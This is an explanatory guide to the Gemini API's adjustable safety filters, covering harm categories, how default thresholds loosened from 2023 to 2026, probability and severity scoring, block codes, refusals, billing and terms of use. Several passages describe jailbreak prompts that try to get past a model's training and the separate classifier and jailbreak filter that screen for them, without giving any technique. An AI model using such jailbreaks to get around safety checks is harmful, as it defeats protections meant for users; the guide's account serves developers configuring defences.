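# Gemini API safety filters and the harm-category settings developers can adjust

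## What the safety settings are and how their defaults have changed

Gemini is Google's family of large language models. Outside developers use it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send requests to the models and receive answers. A shop's website chatbot, for instance, sends each customer's message to Google's servers along with the name of a Gemini model, and the servers return the model's text. The request can also include optional safety settings. Each setting pairs one harm category, such as harassment or hate speech, with a block threshold, the level at which Google's filter starts blocking content in that category.

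Google's default safety settings apply when a developer doesn't specify any. In 2023, the default filters blocked some kinds of content if they had even a low probability of being harmful. For current Gemini models, the same sort of filter is off unless the developer turns it on.

### What can stop a request

Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for its cloud customers, includes a sample program that instructs a Gemini model to "Be as mean as possible" and asks it for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark.

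Google first checks the prompt with fixed filters that run regardless of the developer's settings. On prompts, these filters mainly catch child sexual abuse material. If one flags the prompt, the request ends before the model generates any text.

This prompt is harmless, so it reaches the model, whose own training is the next possible obstacle. Google's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes Gemini models as designed to be safe even under hostile prompting. A model trained this way may refuse, meaning that the model itself declines the request in its reply. A developer who turns off every adjustable filter may still get refusals, because the safety settings only filter text going in and out and don't change the model's behaviour.

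In the sample the model complies and writes its insults. The adjustable filters then score the answer. They are classifiers, separate from the language model, that estimate how likely it is that a text belongs to each harm category. The sample program sets all four categories to the strictest threshold, and in the output that Google prints, the filter rates the insults as medium probability for harassment, with a score of about 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blocks them. The developer's program receives an empty answer and a code for the reason. The model receives no feedback at all. (The fixed protections check the answer too, with the same power to stop it.)

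The filter also rated the severity of these insults as medium. A threshold that blocks only high-rated content would therefore have let the same text through, as would having no filter. If the program ran without the safety settings, Google's default would determine whether the user saw the insults.

Google argues for a separate filter because it does not depend on the model. If a user gets past the model's training with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass it, a classifier that the prompt did not affect still checks the output. Google acknowledges, however, that the filters sometimes block harmless content and sometimes miss harmful content.

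### The two services and the test page

Google offers Gemini to developers through two services. In *It's time for developers and enterprises to build with Gemini Pro*, Banks and Gokturk (2023) announced on 13 December 2023 that one of the models, Gemini Pro, was available through both. The simpler service is the Gemini Developer API. It is accompanied by Google AI Studio, a free web page where developers can try out prompts, get the key that identifies an application to Google, and export working code. At the time of the announcement, AI Studio had a free allowance of 60 requests a minute (Banks and Gokturk, 2023). It was previously called MakerSuite, and 9to5Google (2023) described its audience as individual developers and teams. AI Studio shows the safety settings as a row of sliders, one per category, so developers can see their effect before writing any code.

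Vertex AI, the other service, is part of Google Cloud and serves companies that want to tune the model on their own data or need Google Cloud's security, privacy and compliance controls. It now belongs to a larger product called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. DoiT, a cloud consultancy, dates the rebranding to April 2026. Google currently recommends the Developer API for most developers unless they need specific enterprise controls, and the cloud platform for applications that have matured and need deployment and monitoring tools.

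The adjustable filters for Gemini models differ between the Developer API and Google's cloud platform. On the Developer API, a filter can block either the prompt or the response, according to Google's main guide, *Safety settings*. On the cloud platform, Google describes the adjustable filters as available only for responses. The same settings may therefore not stop the same requests when a developer moves an application from one service to the other.

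### Six categories under PaLM, four under Gemini

Before Gemini, developers could use the PaLM API, named after an earlier Google language model. Google's *Safety settings* guide for that service had six adjustable categories: derogatory, toxic, sexual, violent, medical and dangerous. For derogatory and toxic content the default was "Block most", which stops anything with a low, medium or high probability of being unsafe. For the other four it was "Block some", which starts at medium. (The overview at the top of the same guide gives medium for all six. The detailed table and a later sentence both contradict it, and they are probably right.)

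Those defaults were bound to get in the way of some legitimate products, and Google named a few that might need looser settings:

| Application | Categories it might need to loosen |
|---|---|
| Anti-harassment training app | Derogatory, sexual, toxic |
| Study aid for medical exams | Medical |
| Screenplay writer | Violent, sexual, medical, dangerous |
| Toxicity classifier | Toxic, derogatory |

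The medical category is the clearest example. Google defined it as content "related to medical topics", so a study aid for medical students would trigger the filter in normal use. An anti-harassment course would have a similar problem, since it has to show people what harassment looks like. The PaLM API already let developers of such products remove the adjustable filters by choosing "Block none" for any category, so the later changes concern the default settings.

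Gemini had a shorter list of categories. Text from around the launch, reproduced on the third-party site Mount Kato, mentions settings on four dimensions, though that copy is weak evidence for the details. Google's official guide from July 2024, a more reliable source, listed harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. The default for all four was "Block some", which blocked prompts and responses with a medium or high probability of being harmful. This was probably the default from the start, although the July guide doesn't confirm it.

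Gemini dropped PaLM's violent and medical categories but kept much of the rest under new names. Google's July 2024 description of harassment repeated its old description of derogatory content word for word. For hate speech, Google reused its description of toxic content, "rude, disrespectful, or profane", which is much broader than what most people mean by hate speech. Google has since rewritten both descriptions. If the old and new categories did correspond in this way, the default threshold for blocking rude and derogatory content had already loosened by one step, from low probability to medium, before the later, larger change.

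### September 2024: the filters come off by default

On 24 September 2024 Google released two updated models, Gemini-1.5-Pro-002 and Gemini-1.5-Flash-002. Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) wrote in the announcement, *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*, that Google would still offer its safety filters but would not apply them to these models by default, "so that developers can determine the configuration best suited for their use ...". They also described the models as better at following instructions "while balancing safety".

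The argument is partly convincing, because Google had already published examples of products that its defaults did not suit. But in the announcement, Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick gave percentage gains for mathematics, vision and code, and no figures for how often the filters had blocked harmless text or how much harmful text the new models would produce without them. They also reported that the new models refused less often. Two of the three safeguards that could block a request therefore became weaker on the same day, and a developer who noticed a difference afterwards would have had trouble telling which change caused it.

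Some developers may not have noticed that they had to decide whether to set thresholds. A program can request a model by an alias, a general name that Google points at whichever version it chooses. According to its release notes, Google pointed the alias "gemini-1.5-pro-latest" at the new Pro model on the same day, and did the same with the plain name "gemini-1.5-flash" in November 2024. Because the default depended on the model version, an application that used one of these names and set no thresholds would have gone from filtering at medium probability to no default filtering without any change to its code.

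Google added the new rule to the guide in stages. A 2025 copy hosted by Apidog lists the default as "Block none" for the two -002 models and all newer stable models, and "Block some" for all other models. By November 2025, Google had shut down the Gemini 1.5 models and removed their names from the sentence on defaults, but kept the rule. Read literally, that version left experimental and preview models with the old default, so an application could gain or lose its filters when a model moved from preview to stable release.

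### The civic integrity category

While Google was withdrawing its default filters, it added a new one for elections, which developers noticed before Google documented it. In the forum thread *New safety category "civic integrity"?*, a developer asked about an unexplained category in AI Studio, and afirstenberg (2024) replied on 28 August 2024 that not everyone could see it. Another poster worked out that it appeared only with the new experimental models, a batch of which Google had released on 27 August. Google says it officially released the category on 24 September, the same day as the -002 models.

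The category covering "Election-related queries" had its own defaults. In the November 2025 guide, Google set it to "Block none" for two Gemini 2.0 models. For all other models, it was set to "Block most", the strictest threshold, but only in AI Studio. A developer testing an election question on one of these other models in AI Studio could therefore see a block that might never occur in the finished application, which calls the API directly.

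AI Studio also gained a switch called "Enhanced Civic Answers". In *"Enhanced Civic Answers" in Safety Settings?*, pcfrankplads observed that it was on by default, and a reply in that thread explained that it was meant to limit harmful and biased answers to election prompts. In a 2025 version of its code library for the Developer API, Google marked the civic integrity category as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop using it, and pointed them to the enhanced civic answers option instead.

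Google's cloud documentation is more explicit. By 4 September 2025 it included a note that Google no longer supported the election filter, and the note is still in Google's *Class HarmCategory (2.4.0)*, updated in October 2026. The main guide took longer to change. Ystone, in *Inconsistent behavior of HARM_CATEGORY_CIVIC_INTEGRITY in the documentation*, asked which version was correct and still had no answer two weeks after a promise to check with the engineers. The main guide no longer lists the category, but Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, written for developers of mobile and web apps, still lists it for "select models and regions". The filter appears to have been discontinued, so relying on it in an election product would be risky.

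### The present default

The current guide, in a copy from October 2026, lists Off as the default for every category in Gemini 2.5 and all later models. The cloud platform has the same default. The successive versions of the guide compare as follows.

| Source and date | Adjustable categories | Default if the developer sets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Google, PaLM API guide, 2023 | Six | From low probability for derogatory and toxic; from medium for the rest |
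| Google, Gemini guide, July 2024 | Four | From medium probability |
| Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, September 2024 | Four, plus civic integrity | No filters applied on the -002 models |
| Google, Gemini guide, November 2025 | Five, with civic integrity | Block none for newer stable models, from medium for others; civic integrity separate |
| Google, Gemini guide, October 2026 | Five, with a jailbreak filter in place of civic integrity | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later |

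The last step, from "Block none" to "Off", is slightly more than a change of wording. Under "Block none", the filter still scores the content and returns its ratings, so the developer can see what it would have blocked. Under "Off", Google says, no ratings are returned. It is unclear when this step happened. Gemini 2.5 had been in stable release since June 2025, so the November 2025 guide gave "Block none" as the default for models that the current guide lists as "Off". Google may have changed the default between the two guides or only corrected its description.

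Outdated statements remain elsewhere, and some could mislead developers about whether any filter is running. The November 2025 guide still described blocking from medium probability as the default, although a later sentence on the same page gave "Block none" as the default for the newer stable models. On the cloud platform's page, one code sample still labels the medium threshold as the default, while the text above it gives the default as Off.

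Google's stated reason has also changed, from the developer's freedom to choose in 2024 to "the model's inherent safety" in the current guide. Google says this makes the default behaviour adequate for most uses. Its advice to adjust the settings only if the application consistently requires it has hardly changed since PaLM. A developer who followed that advice in 2023 kept a filter running, but one who follows it now leaves the filter off because the default has changed.

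The change in defaults shifted the decision about how much risk of harmful text to accept from Google to developers, who also have to notice that they have this decision to make. Under the old default, settings left unadjusted blocked too much, and the developer of the medical study aid would soon find out because the product would not work. If developers don't adjust the new default, their applications rely on the model's training and the fixed protections, and a user may be the first to discover that something harmful got through.

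According to Google's main guide, most applications can safely keep the default settings, but its guidance for cloud customers is narrower. There, Google recommends the defaults for "Workflows where no malicious input is expected" and suggests the adjustable filters as a base level of safety for anything that faces users. Developers of a public chatbot should expect malicious input, so the narrower recommendation seems better for that kind of product. Google also reminds developers who choose the looser thresholds that their applications must still comply with its Prohibited Use Policy. That reminder applies equally to developers who have never opened the settings, because the default is now at least as loose as any threshold in the warning.

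## Choosing the categories and thresholds

Developers who want adjustable filtering have to request it separately for each category. Google applies its default, which is Off for current models, to any category the developer leaves out. The first code example in Google's main guide sets only the hate speech filter, at the strictest threshold. An application using that code would have no adjustable filter for harassment, sexually explicit content or dangerous content.

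### The four main categories and the jailbreak filter

Google describes the four main categories in different words for its two services:

| Category | Developer API | Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Abuse, threats, or content meant to bully, torment or ridicule | Threatening, intimidating, bullying or abusive comments about another individual |
| Hate speech | Promotes violence or incites hatred against people because of certain attributes | Negative or harmful comments about identity or protected attributes |
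| Sexually explicit | Sexually explicit material | References to sexual acts, or other lewd content |
| Dangerous content | Promotes, facilitates or enables dangerous activities | Promotes or enables access to harmful goods, services and activities |

The Vertex AI wording for hate speech looks broader than the Developer API's. A dismissive remark about a religion is a negative comment about identity, but few people would say it incites hatred. Likewise, a sex education leaflet refers to sexual acts without being explicit material. The difference may be only in the wording, however, because Google Cloud uses the Developer API's wording in its own technical list of categories. Neither version shows what the classifier flags in practice, so developers have to find out by testing.

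Google's guide for mobile and web apps describes the categories most specifically. Its description of dangerous content includes instructions for harmful acts, illegal goods, weapons and self-harm, so the makers of a mental health app should look closely at that category. No category covers profanity or fictional violence by name, now that PaLM's violent category is gone. Google gives video game dialogue as an example of a product that might need a looser setting, since a developer may accept more content rated as dangerous there. For images, Google Cloud lists a separate version of each of the four categories.

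The filter for the fifth category, jailbreak, checks prompts on any subject for attempts to get around the model's defences. Google describes the other adjustable filters on Vertex AI as covering only responses. The jailbreak filter is free and off by default, and setting any threshold other than OFF turns it on. At BLOCK_NONE, it rates prompts without blocking them.

In Google's example for the jailbreak filter, the code sets the threshold to BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH, but the sample result shows a blocked prompt with a severity score of 0.77 and the label medium, which that threshold should let through. The result probably comes from a run with a stricter setting. Developers who turn this filter on would do better to look at the ratings of their own users' prompts than to rely on the example.

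### What each threshold lets through

For each category, the filter gives a text one of four levels: negligible, low, medium or high. The threshold determines which levels get through.

| API value | Name in AI Studio | Levels it lets through | Ratings returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE | Block most | Negligible | Yes |
| BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE | Block some | Negligible and low | Yes |
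| BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH | Block few | Negligible, low and medium | Yes |
| BLOCK_NONE | Not listed | All | Yes |
| OFF | Off | All | No |

The threshold names in AI Studio can be misleading. "Block most", for example, would block very little in an application whose responses nearly all rate negligible. The value HARM_BLOCK_THRESHOLD_UNSPECIFIED applies the default threshold.

BLOCK_NONE and OFF both let through everything that the fixed protections don't stop, but only BLOCK_NONE returns ratings. Google recommends BLOCK_NONE to developers who want to feed the ratings into their own moderation system. OFF makes more sense if the ratings would serve no purpose, such as when a Gemini model is itself moderating other people's posts. In its guide to that use, *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation*, Google Cloud advises developers to turn the built-in filters off so that they don't interfere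 with moderation.

Google describes BLOCK_NONE on Vertex AI as a restricted field that is unavailable to some users on generally available models, meaning those past the preview stage. Google doesn't specify in the guide who has access or how to apply. In 2024, customers of a different Google product could use the *Agents Safety Filter Allowlist Form* to request the removal of automated filtering, and Google typically removed it for approved customers in three to five business days. That form didn't cover the Gemini API.

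The restriction is odd, because OFF blocks just as little and is the default. The restriction only prevents developers from seeing a high-rated text together with its ratings. A developer without access can get most of the same information by setting BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH. Google's samples include ratings for both passed and blocked responses, so only the text of the blocked ones would be missing.

BLOCK_NONE hasn't always behaved as Google describes it. In the forum thread *Flash 2-0 doesn't respect BLOCK_NONE on ALL harm categories*, a developer reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash stopped any request that reached high probability in one category, whatever the threshold. Switching to OFF solved the problem, though at the time OFF caused an error on other models. In *Why am i still seeing "Content blocked?"*, someone suggested the same switch to a Gemini 3 Pro user who had set BLOCK_NONE everywhere.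 They also pointed out that some underlying filters can't be turned off, which could equally explain the blocks.

### Probability and severity

A text that clearly belongs to a harm category may do less harm than one that is a doubtful match. Google gives the example of "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The filter might give the first sentence a higher probability of being unsafe, while a reader might consider the second more severe.

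Suppose the filter rated a sentence describing a punch as medium probability, and one describing a more severe attack, a slashing, as low. On the Developer API, BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE would block the first and allow the second, because this service blocks on probability alone. It doesn't return severity ratings either, so the developer couldn't use them to correct for this afterwards.

Vertex AI has two blocking methods. The PROBABILITY method works like the Developer API. The SEVERITY method blocks a text if either its probability score or its severity score reaches the threshold. With the same ratings and thresholds, it blocks everything that the PROBABILITY method would block, and sometimes more. If the slashing sentence had a severity rating of medium, the SEVERITY method would block it too.

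The extra blocks under the SEVERITY method can include answers a developer wants to keep. Google's guide for mobile and web apps lists medical or historical discussions that mention violence as examples of low probability with high severity, so a history tutoring app that uses this method could lose those answers. The same guide lists friendly insults as an example of high probability with low severity, and both methods would block those. Neither method can block only text that rates high on both scores, so a developer who wants that rule has to collect the ratings under BLOCK_NONE and write the rule into the application.

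Google's documentation is inconsistent about which method Vertex AI uses by default. The cloud guide lists SEVERITY, but the *SafetySetting* page of Google Cloud's technical reference lists the probability score, both in the version last updated in October 2025 and in the August 2026 copy. The documentation for Google's Java library also lists the probability score. The guide is more likely to be right for current models. Google added a note to the guide's June 2026 version that models older than Gemini 1.5 default to PROBABILITY, so the reference may describe those older models.

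Developers on Vertex AI can avoid the question by always setting the method themselves. They should also set the thresholds, because the cloud guide lists both Off and medium as the default. The Developer API has no method to choose, and Google's web library returns an error if a developer tries to set one.

The filters in the Google Cloud console, the website where customers can try out prompts and settings by hand, use only the probability score. Programs use the SEVERITY method by default, so a developer who chooses thresholds in the console and then uses them in a program may see blocks that never occurred in testing.

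### Google's sample ratings

Google's cloud guide shows the ratings for a response that the filter blocked as dangerous content. The table gives the scores to two decimal places and adds, for each category, which of the three active thresholds would block the response.

| Category | Probability | Severity | Blocked using both scores | Blocked using probability only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.11, negligible | 0.28, low | At BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE | Never |
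| Dangerous content | 0.95, high | 0.43, medium | At all three | At all three |
| Harassment | 0.11, negligible | 0.19, negligible | Never | Never |
| Sexually explicit | 0.23, negligible | 0.09, negligible | Never | Never |

The choice of method affects only the hate speech result. If the method uses both probability and severity, the low severity is enough for the strictest threshold to block the response. If it uses only probability, the rating is negligible and no threshold blocks it. For dangerous content, even BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH blocks the response under either method, because both use its high probability. One blocked category is enough to withhold the whole response, so loosening the hate speech setting would not have released this one.

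A developer might be tempted to read cut-offs from these numbers, for example that a severity of 0.19 is negligible, 0.28 is low and 0.43 is medium. Other samples in the same guide rule out a common scale. In the Java sample, a harassment severity of only 0.22 has the label medium, and in the jailbreak sample 0.77 is still medium. Google may use different cut-offs for each category, or it may have changed them between the dates of the samples. It is safer to work with the labels, since the thresholds depend on those, and not to carry a numerical cut-off from one category to another. (On the Developer API there are only labels.)

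The samples are also a poor guide to current models. The Python sample names Gemini 2.5 Flash in the June 2026 version of the guide and Gemini 3.5 Flash in the July version, but the scores are identical to the last digit. Google evidently changed the model's name without rerunning the program.

The samples show how much the result can vary for one prompt. The Python, Java and Go samples all send the stubbed-toe request described earlier, with the same thresholds. The probability score for harassment is 0.72 in the Python sample, 0.46 in the Java sample and 0.0003 in the Go sample, where the response passes. The filter scores the response, and the model can write a different one each time. In the Go run, the model may have written something milder or declined the request. A developer who tests a prompt once therefore learns little about how often the filter will block the response.

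### Choosing a threshold from test data

Developers can best choose a threshold by counting how many acceptable responses it would block in their own application and how many harmful ones it would miss. *Enhance Gemini model security with content filters and system instructions* (Ahmed and Iyer, 2025), by two Google Cloud product managers, recommends using separate sets of harmful and benign examples for this. Google Cloud's advice on using Gemini as a moderator similarly recommends measuring precision and recall on a representative dataset. For a filter, precision is the share of blocked texts that should have been blocked, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter catches.

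To get these counts, the developer collects typical requests, plus some borderline and hostile ones, and sends each several times through generateContent, the older way of sending a request to Gemini. Every category should be set to BLOCK_NONE so that the API returns both the text and the ratings. Someone then labels each response acceptable or harmful by the application's own standards, preferably without seeing the ratings. One round of data is enough to compare all the thresholds, because a threshold only determines which ratings lead to a block.

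Suppose a team building a chatbot for history students collects 200 responses about wartime propaganda. It judges 180 acceptable and 20 harmful, then sorts them by their hate speech rating.

| Rating | Acceptable | Harmful | Wrong blocks if blocking starts here | Misses if blocking starts here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 150 | 2 | n/a | n/a |
| Low | 18 | 3 | 30 | 2 |
| Medium | 9 | 6 | 12 | 5 |
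| High | 3 | 9 | 3 | 11 |

Changing the threshold from BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH to BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE catches six more harmful responses but also wrongly blocks nine more harmless ones. Changing it again to BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE catches only three more harmful responses and wrongly blocks another eighteen. Unless missing a harmful response would have very serious consequences, the team would probably stop at BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE. At that setting, the filter blocks 27 responses, 15 of them correctly, for a precision of 56% and a recall of 75%.

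That precision is much too optimistic for real use, because a tenth of the test responses are harmful and real traffic probably contains a far smaller share. If one response in a thousand were harmful, the medium threshold would wrongly block about 670 of 10,000 responses and catch seven or eight of the ten harmful ones. BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH would wrongly block about 170 and catch four or five, so the team might well prefer it. The team should also collect more harmful examples, because with only 20, a single response changes the recall by five percentage points.

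On Vertex AI, the team can compare the two blocking methods with the same data. For the SEVERITY method, it uses the higher of each response's probability and severity labels. For the PROBABILITY method, it ignores severity. With either method, it should repeat the count for each category and check how many responses the chosen thresholds would block in total, because four filters that each wrongly block a few responses can together block a noticeable share of acceptable text.

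Google says it doesn't update the adjustable filters for a model version after release, though it may change them for a future version. The counts should therefore remain useful until the application moves to another model, when the team has to repeat the test.

Developers should check that the model returns ratings before collecting any data, because all this depends on them. Google's main guide now covers the Interactions API, the newer way of sending requests, and lists OFF and the three active thresholds but not BLOCK_NONE. The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents* reports that the older interface still works, but new agent features will appear only in the newer one. In October 2026, a Google guide covering current models such as Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash still described BLOCK_NONE as returning ratings.

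Models may still differ in the ratings they return. In *Safety Filters not working for gemini-2.5-flash-image*, Yash0314 reported setting all four text categories to the strictest threshold and getting an empty list of ratings from that image model, while Gemini 2.0 Flash returned full ratings for the same input. The settings did not cover the separate image categories, which may partly explain the result. A program should treat an empty list as missing data, not as a negligible rating.

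A full list of ratings doesn't prove that the filter works well. In *Gemini Flash 2.0/2.5 safety settings don't work*, perfect_strangers described sending a statement that called for wiping out an identity group and getting a rating of negligible. The test set includes harmful examples to catch misses like this.

If a model returns no ratings, the developer can run the test once at each active threshold and count the blocks. This takes more requests, and the counts will differ partly because the responses vary between runs. The developer also can't read the blocked responses, so someone has to judge from the prompt alone whether each block was justified.

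## Finding out why a request was blocked

An empty reply may mean that a filter blocked the request, but the application may also have reached its length limit or sent a badly formed request. To find the cause, the developer checks whether Google blocked the prompt or the response, reads the returned code, and works out whether any safety setting affects that code. The details depend on the API, because generateContent treats a block as a success and the Interactions API treats it as an error.

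### Blocks under generateContent

A program that only checks for failed requests will miss every block under generateContent. According to an answer in the forum thread *FinishReason*, the server returns HTTP status code 200, which means success, even when a filter stops the model. The reason for the block is in the body of the reply. Google's list of HTTP errors for generateContent is consistent with this, as it has no entry for safety blocks. A 400 error on that list means a different problem, such as a typo in the request.

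The program should check the `promptFeedback` field first. If it contains a `blockReason`, Google blocked the prompt. If Google blocked the response, `promptFeedback` is missing or empty, the response has no text, and the reason code is in the `finishReason` field of the candidate, Google's name for one answer from the model.

The order in which a program checks the response matters, because a blocked prompt can still return a candidate. Google's guide for mobile and web apps describes a prompt block as returning no candidates, but in *Getting PROHIBITED_CONTENT error with Gemini 3 pro API*, Parakh_Agarwal posted a response that had both a prompt block and an empty candidate. A program that only tested for an empty candidate list would have missed that block. The message in the response attributed the block to an input image, although the count of tokens (the units in which models process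 content) listed only text. The codes are probably more reliable than the messages.

The code SAFETY means that an adjustable filter blocked the request. The reply normally includes the safety ratings, with "blocked: true" beside the category responsible, so the developer can compare that rating with the threshold and decide whether to loosen the threshold.

No safety setting affects the other common codes. PROHIBITED_CONTENT comes from a fixed protection and usually means child sexual abuse material, according to Google. SPII stands for sensitive personally identifiable information, such as bank account or national ID numbers, and applies only to responses. RECITATION means the response may have copied existing text, which Google's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* treats as a potential copyright violation.

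OTHER is the hardest block reason to act on. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* says it means the content may violate the terms of service or be "otherwise unsupported". The cloud guide also mentions unsupported languages, which a developer can at least check quickly.

Google's cloud guide lists three codes for a blocked prompt, while the technical reference for the same platform lists seven, including SAFETY, JAILBREAK and BLOCKLIST. A program therefore needs to handle codes that its developer has never seen.

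### Errors from the Interactions API

In the Interactions API, a blocked request fails with an HTTP 400 error and returns no text. The error contains a code and a message. The code `safety` means that a filter stopped either the prompt or the response. The codes `jailbreak`, `prohibited_content` and `blocklist` apply only to the prompt, and their messages start with "Input blocked:".

This makes blocks harder to overlook but also harder to diagnose. The error doesn't include the harm category, safety ratings or "blocked" mark that generateContent returns. If the code is safety, the developer can't be sure whether the prompt or the response triggered the filter. Google's sample message for this code recommends modifying the input, but the input may not be the problem if the filter rejected the response to an ordinary question.

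The developer can often find the category by running the same prompt in AI Studio with the same settings. If a "Content blocked" message appears, hovering over it shows the category and its probability. The developer can also send the prompt through generateContent. Neither method is certain to reproduce a response block, because responses vary between runs.

A 400 error can also mean an invalid parameter or a billing problem, so the program has to read the error code as well as the HTTP status. Google's full list of errors also includes recitation, spii, language and content_blocked, plus separate codes for images, but omits jailbreak, which is in the safety guide. For interactions that run in the background, the code appears in a list of errors after the status changes to "failed". For streamed interactions, it arrives as an error event.

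Google's troubleshooting advice is not to retry 400 errors automatically, and the error list recommends changing the input first. Repeatedly sending an identical request after a block is unlikely to help and uses up quota.

### What each code means for the developer

Codes in capitals are from generateContent and those in lower case are from the Interactions API.

| Signal | Source | Can a safety setting change it? | What to do next |
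|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETY, safety | Usually an adjustable filter | Usually | Find the category, then test a looser threshold |
| JAILBREAK, jailbreak | Jailbreak filter, on the prompt | Yes | Read the prompt; adjust the filter if it was innocent |
| PROHIBITED_CONTENT, prohibited_content | Fixed protection | No | Stop the request; report a clear mistake |
| SPII, spii | Fixed protection for personal data | No | Remove personal details the task doesn't need |
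| RECITATION, recitation | Citation filter | No | Ask for original wording; make the prompt more specific |
| BLOCKLIST, blocklist | List of forbidden terms | No | Check the prompt or response for such terms |
| MODEL_ARMOR | Model Armor, a separate Google Cloud security service | No | Check that service's own settings |
| OTHER, content_blocked | Unspecified | None that Google names | Check the language and the terms of use, then report it |
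| language | Unsupported language | No | Use a supported language |
| MAX_TOKENS | Length limit | No | Raise the limit or ask for less |
| STOP, with text that declines | The model itself | No | Clarify the task in the instructions |

The entry for safety is "usually" because Google describes that code only as coming from "a safety filter". If a developer has set every category to Off and still receives the code, the cause is probably a fixed protection rather than an adjustable filter.

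For RECITATION, Google also suggests raising the temperature, which makes the model's word choice more varied. For personal data, Google offers a separate tool that can mask sensitive details in a prompt before the model receives it.

### The fixed protections

Google describes the protections that developers can't adjust differently from page to page:

| Google page | Fixed protections it lists |
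|---|---|
| Main guide for the Developer API | "Core harms", with child safety as the example |
| Cloud guide to the filters | Child sexual abuse material and personal data |
| Cloud overview of safety tools | Child sexual abuse material and copied text |
| Guide for mobile and web apps | Child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, plus filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal data |

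Every list includes child safety. The lists differ on copied text mostly in how they classify it, since the cloud guide puts it under a separate citation filter. No safety setting controls that filter.

Blocks involving cyberattacks and dangerous weapons are harder to trace to a cause. In its guide for mobile and web apps, Google describes protections against both as built into all Gemini models and always active, but the fixed filters it lists cover only child sexual abuse material and personal data. There is no specific block code for cyberattacks or weapons. Some of this protection may come from the model's training, in which case the developer would see a refusal with no block code.

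Weapons also belong to the adjustable dangerous content category, so a developer can't tell from a prompt's subject which protection blocked it. If a hunting shop's chatbot gets SAFETY with a high rating for dangerous content, its developer can reconsider the threshold for that category, but no setting will unblock a request that gets PROHIBITED_CONTENT.

Google relaxes its cyber protections for some customers, but not through the safety settings. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google was offering the model first to trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists the programme under "Trusted Access". Google's cloud price list also includes "Cyber Permissive" versions of Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, probably for the same kind of customer.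 For the Argon version, Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days to check for abuse. If these protections keep blocking a security firm's legitimate work, the firm would do better to ask Google about vetted access than to experiment with thresholds.

### Telling a refusal from a block

A reply such as "I can't help with that" is a refusal by the model if it arrives as ordinary text with the finish reason STOP. The model wrote it to a natural end like any other answer, so generateContent records a normal finish. Google explains in its image generation guide that a model declining an unsafe request usually does so in text, with STOP, while a filter block has its own code. The same reasoning applies to text models. Under the Interactions API, a refusal should arrive as a successful interaction, not as a 400 error.

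Changing the safety settings won't reverse this refusal. If the model has misunderstood a legitimate task, the developer can explain the application's purpose in the system instructions, standing directions sent with the user's prompt. Another model may respond differently.

A program can count blocks by their codes, but it can't count refusals this way because a refusal has the same code as a good answer. To find out how common refusals are, someone has to read a sample of replies or have another model sort them.

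### What to show users and how to report a mistake

Google's guide for mobile and web apps warns against crashing or showing a blank screen after a block. It recommends a friendly message saying that the app couldn't fulfil the request under its content guidelines. If the filter blocked the response, the message shouldn't imply that the user did something wrong, since the question may have been harmless. Usually only the developer needs the exact code.

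Reporting a wrong block is harder. The PROHIBITED_CONTENT message that Parakh_Agarwal received included a "send feedback" link for suspected errors. The link led to the troubleshooting guide, which has no form for reporting wrong blocks and refers questions to Google's developer forum. AI Studio also has a "Send feedback" button, which Google recommends for persistent server errors. It seems a reasonable place to report blocks too.

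A useful report includes the model's name, the time, the code and any ratings. The forum is public, so developers should leave out their users' private text, and they should never post material that might be illegal.

### Whether blocked requests cost money

A request blocked under the Interactions API should be free on the Developer API. According to Google's *Billing*, requests that fail with a 400 or 500 error are not charged for tokens but still count against the developer's quota.

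Blocked generateContent requests are probably billed, because they return HTTP 200 and the billing exemption doesn't cover requests that do. On the cloud platform, Google charges only for requests that return 200 and makes no exception for blocked ones, according to its *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

Google's sample replies suggest that the charge for a blocked request covers the prompt but not the withheld text. In the sample blocked response, the prompt token count and the total are both 38. From 1 December 2026, the standard global price for Gemini 4 Argon is $4 per million input tokens, so a blocked prompt of 1,000 tokens would cost 0.4 cents. An application that automatically resends long documents after each block could still run up a noticeable bill.

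### What the terms require when filters are loose or off

Google's current *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), effective 23 March 2026, cover the Developer API and AI Studio and make developers responsible for choosing the "necessary and appropriate" safety settings for their use. Developers may not try to bypass the protective measures, and applications with less restrictive settings "may be subject to Google's review and approval".

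Google was more cautious in the version of 20 May 2025, which told developers to lower the settings only if this was necessary and appropriate. That advice would make little sense now, because the default is Off and can't be lowered further. The clause about review remains, but is now harder to interpret. Read broadly, "less restrictive" could describe every application that keeps the defaults, and Google can hardly intend to review all of those.

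The terms prohibit some uses of the API, however strict the filter settings are. These include clinical practice, providing medical advice, and applications aimed at people under 18 or likely to attract them, such as a tutoring app for schoolchildren.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) limits what an application may produce, whatever filter thresholds the developer sets. The policy bans harassment, hate speech, malware and content that facilitates self-harm, among other things. It also bans sexually explicit content made for pornography or sexual gratification, so turning off the sexually explicit filter doesn't give a developer permission to offer it. Google may, at its discretion, make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit clearly outweighs the harm, so a novelist's writing tool might qualify.

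Google provides the Off setting and makes it the default, so choosing it is not in itself an attempt to bypass the protections. The policy's examples of circumvention include manipulating the model into breaking the policy.

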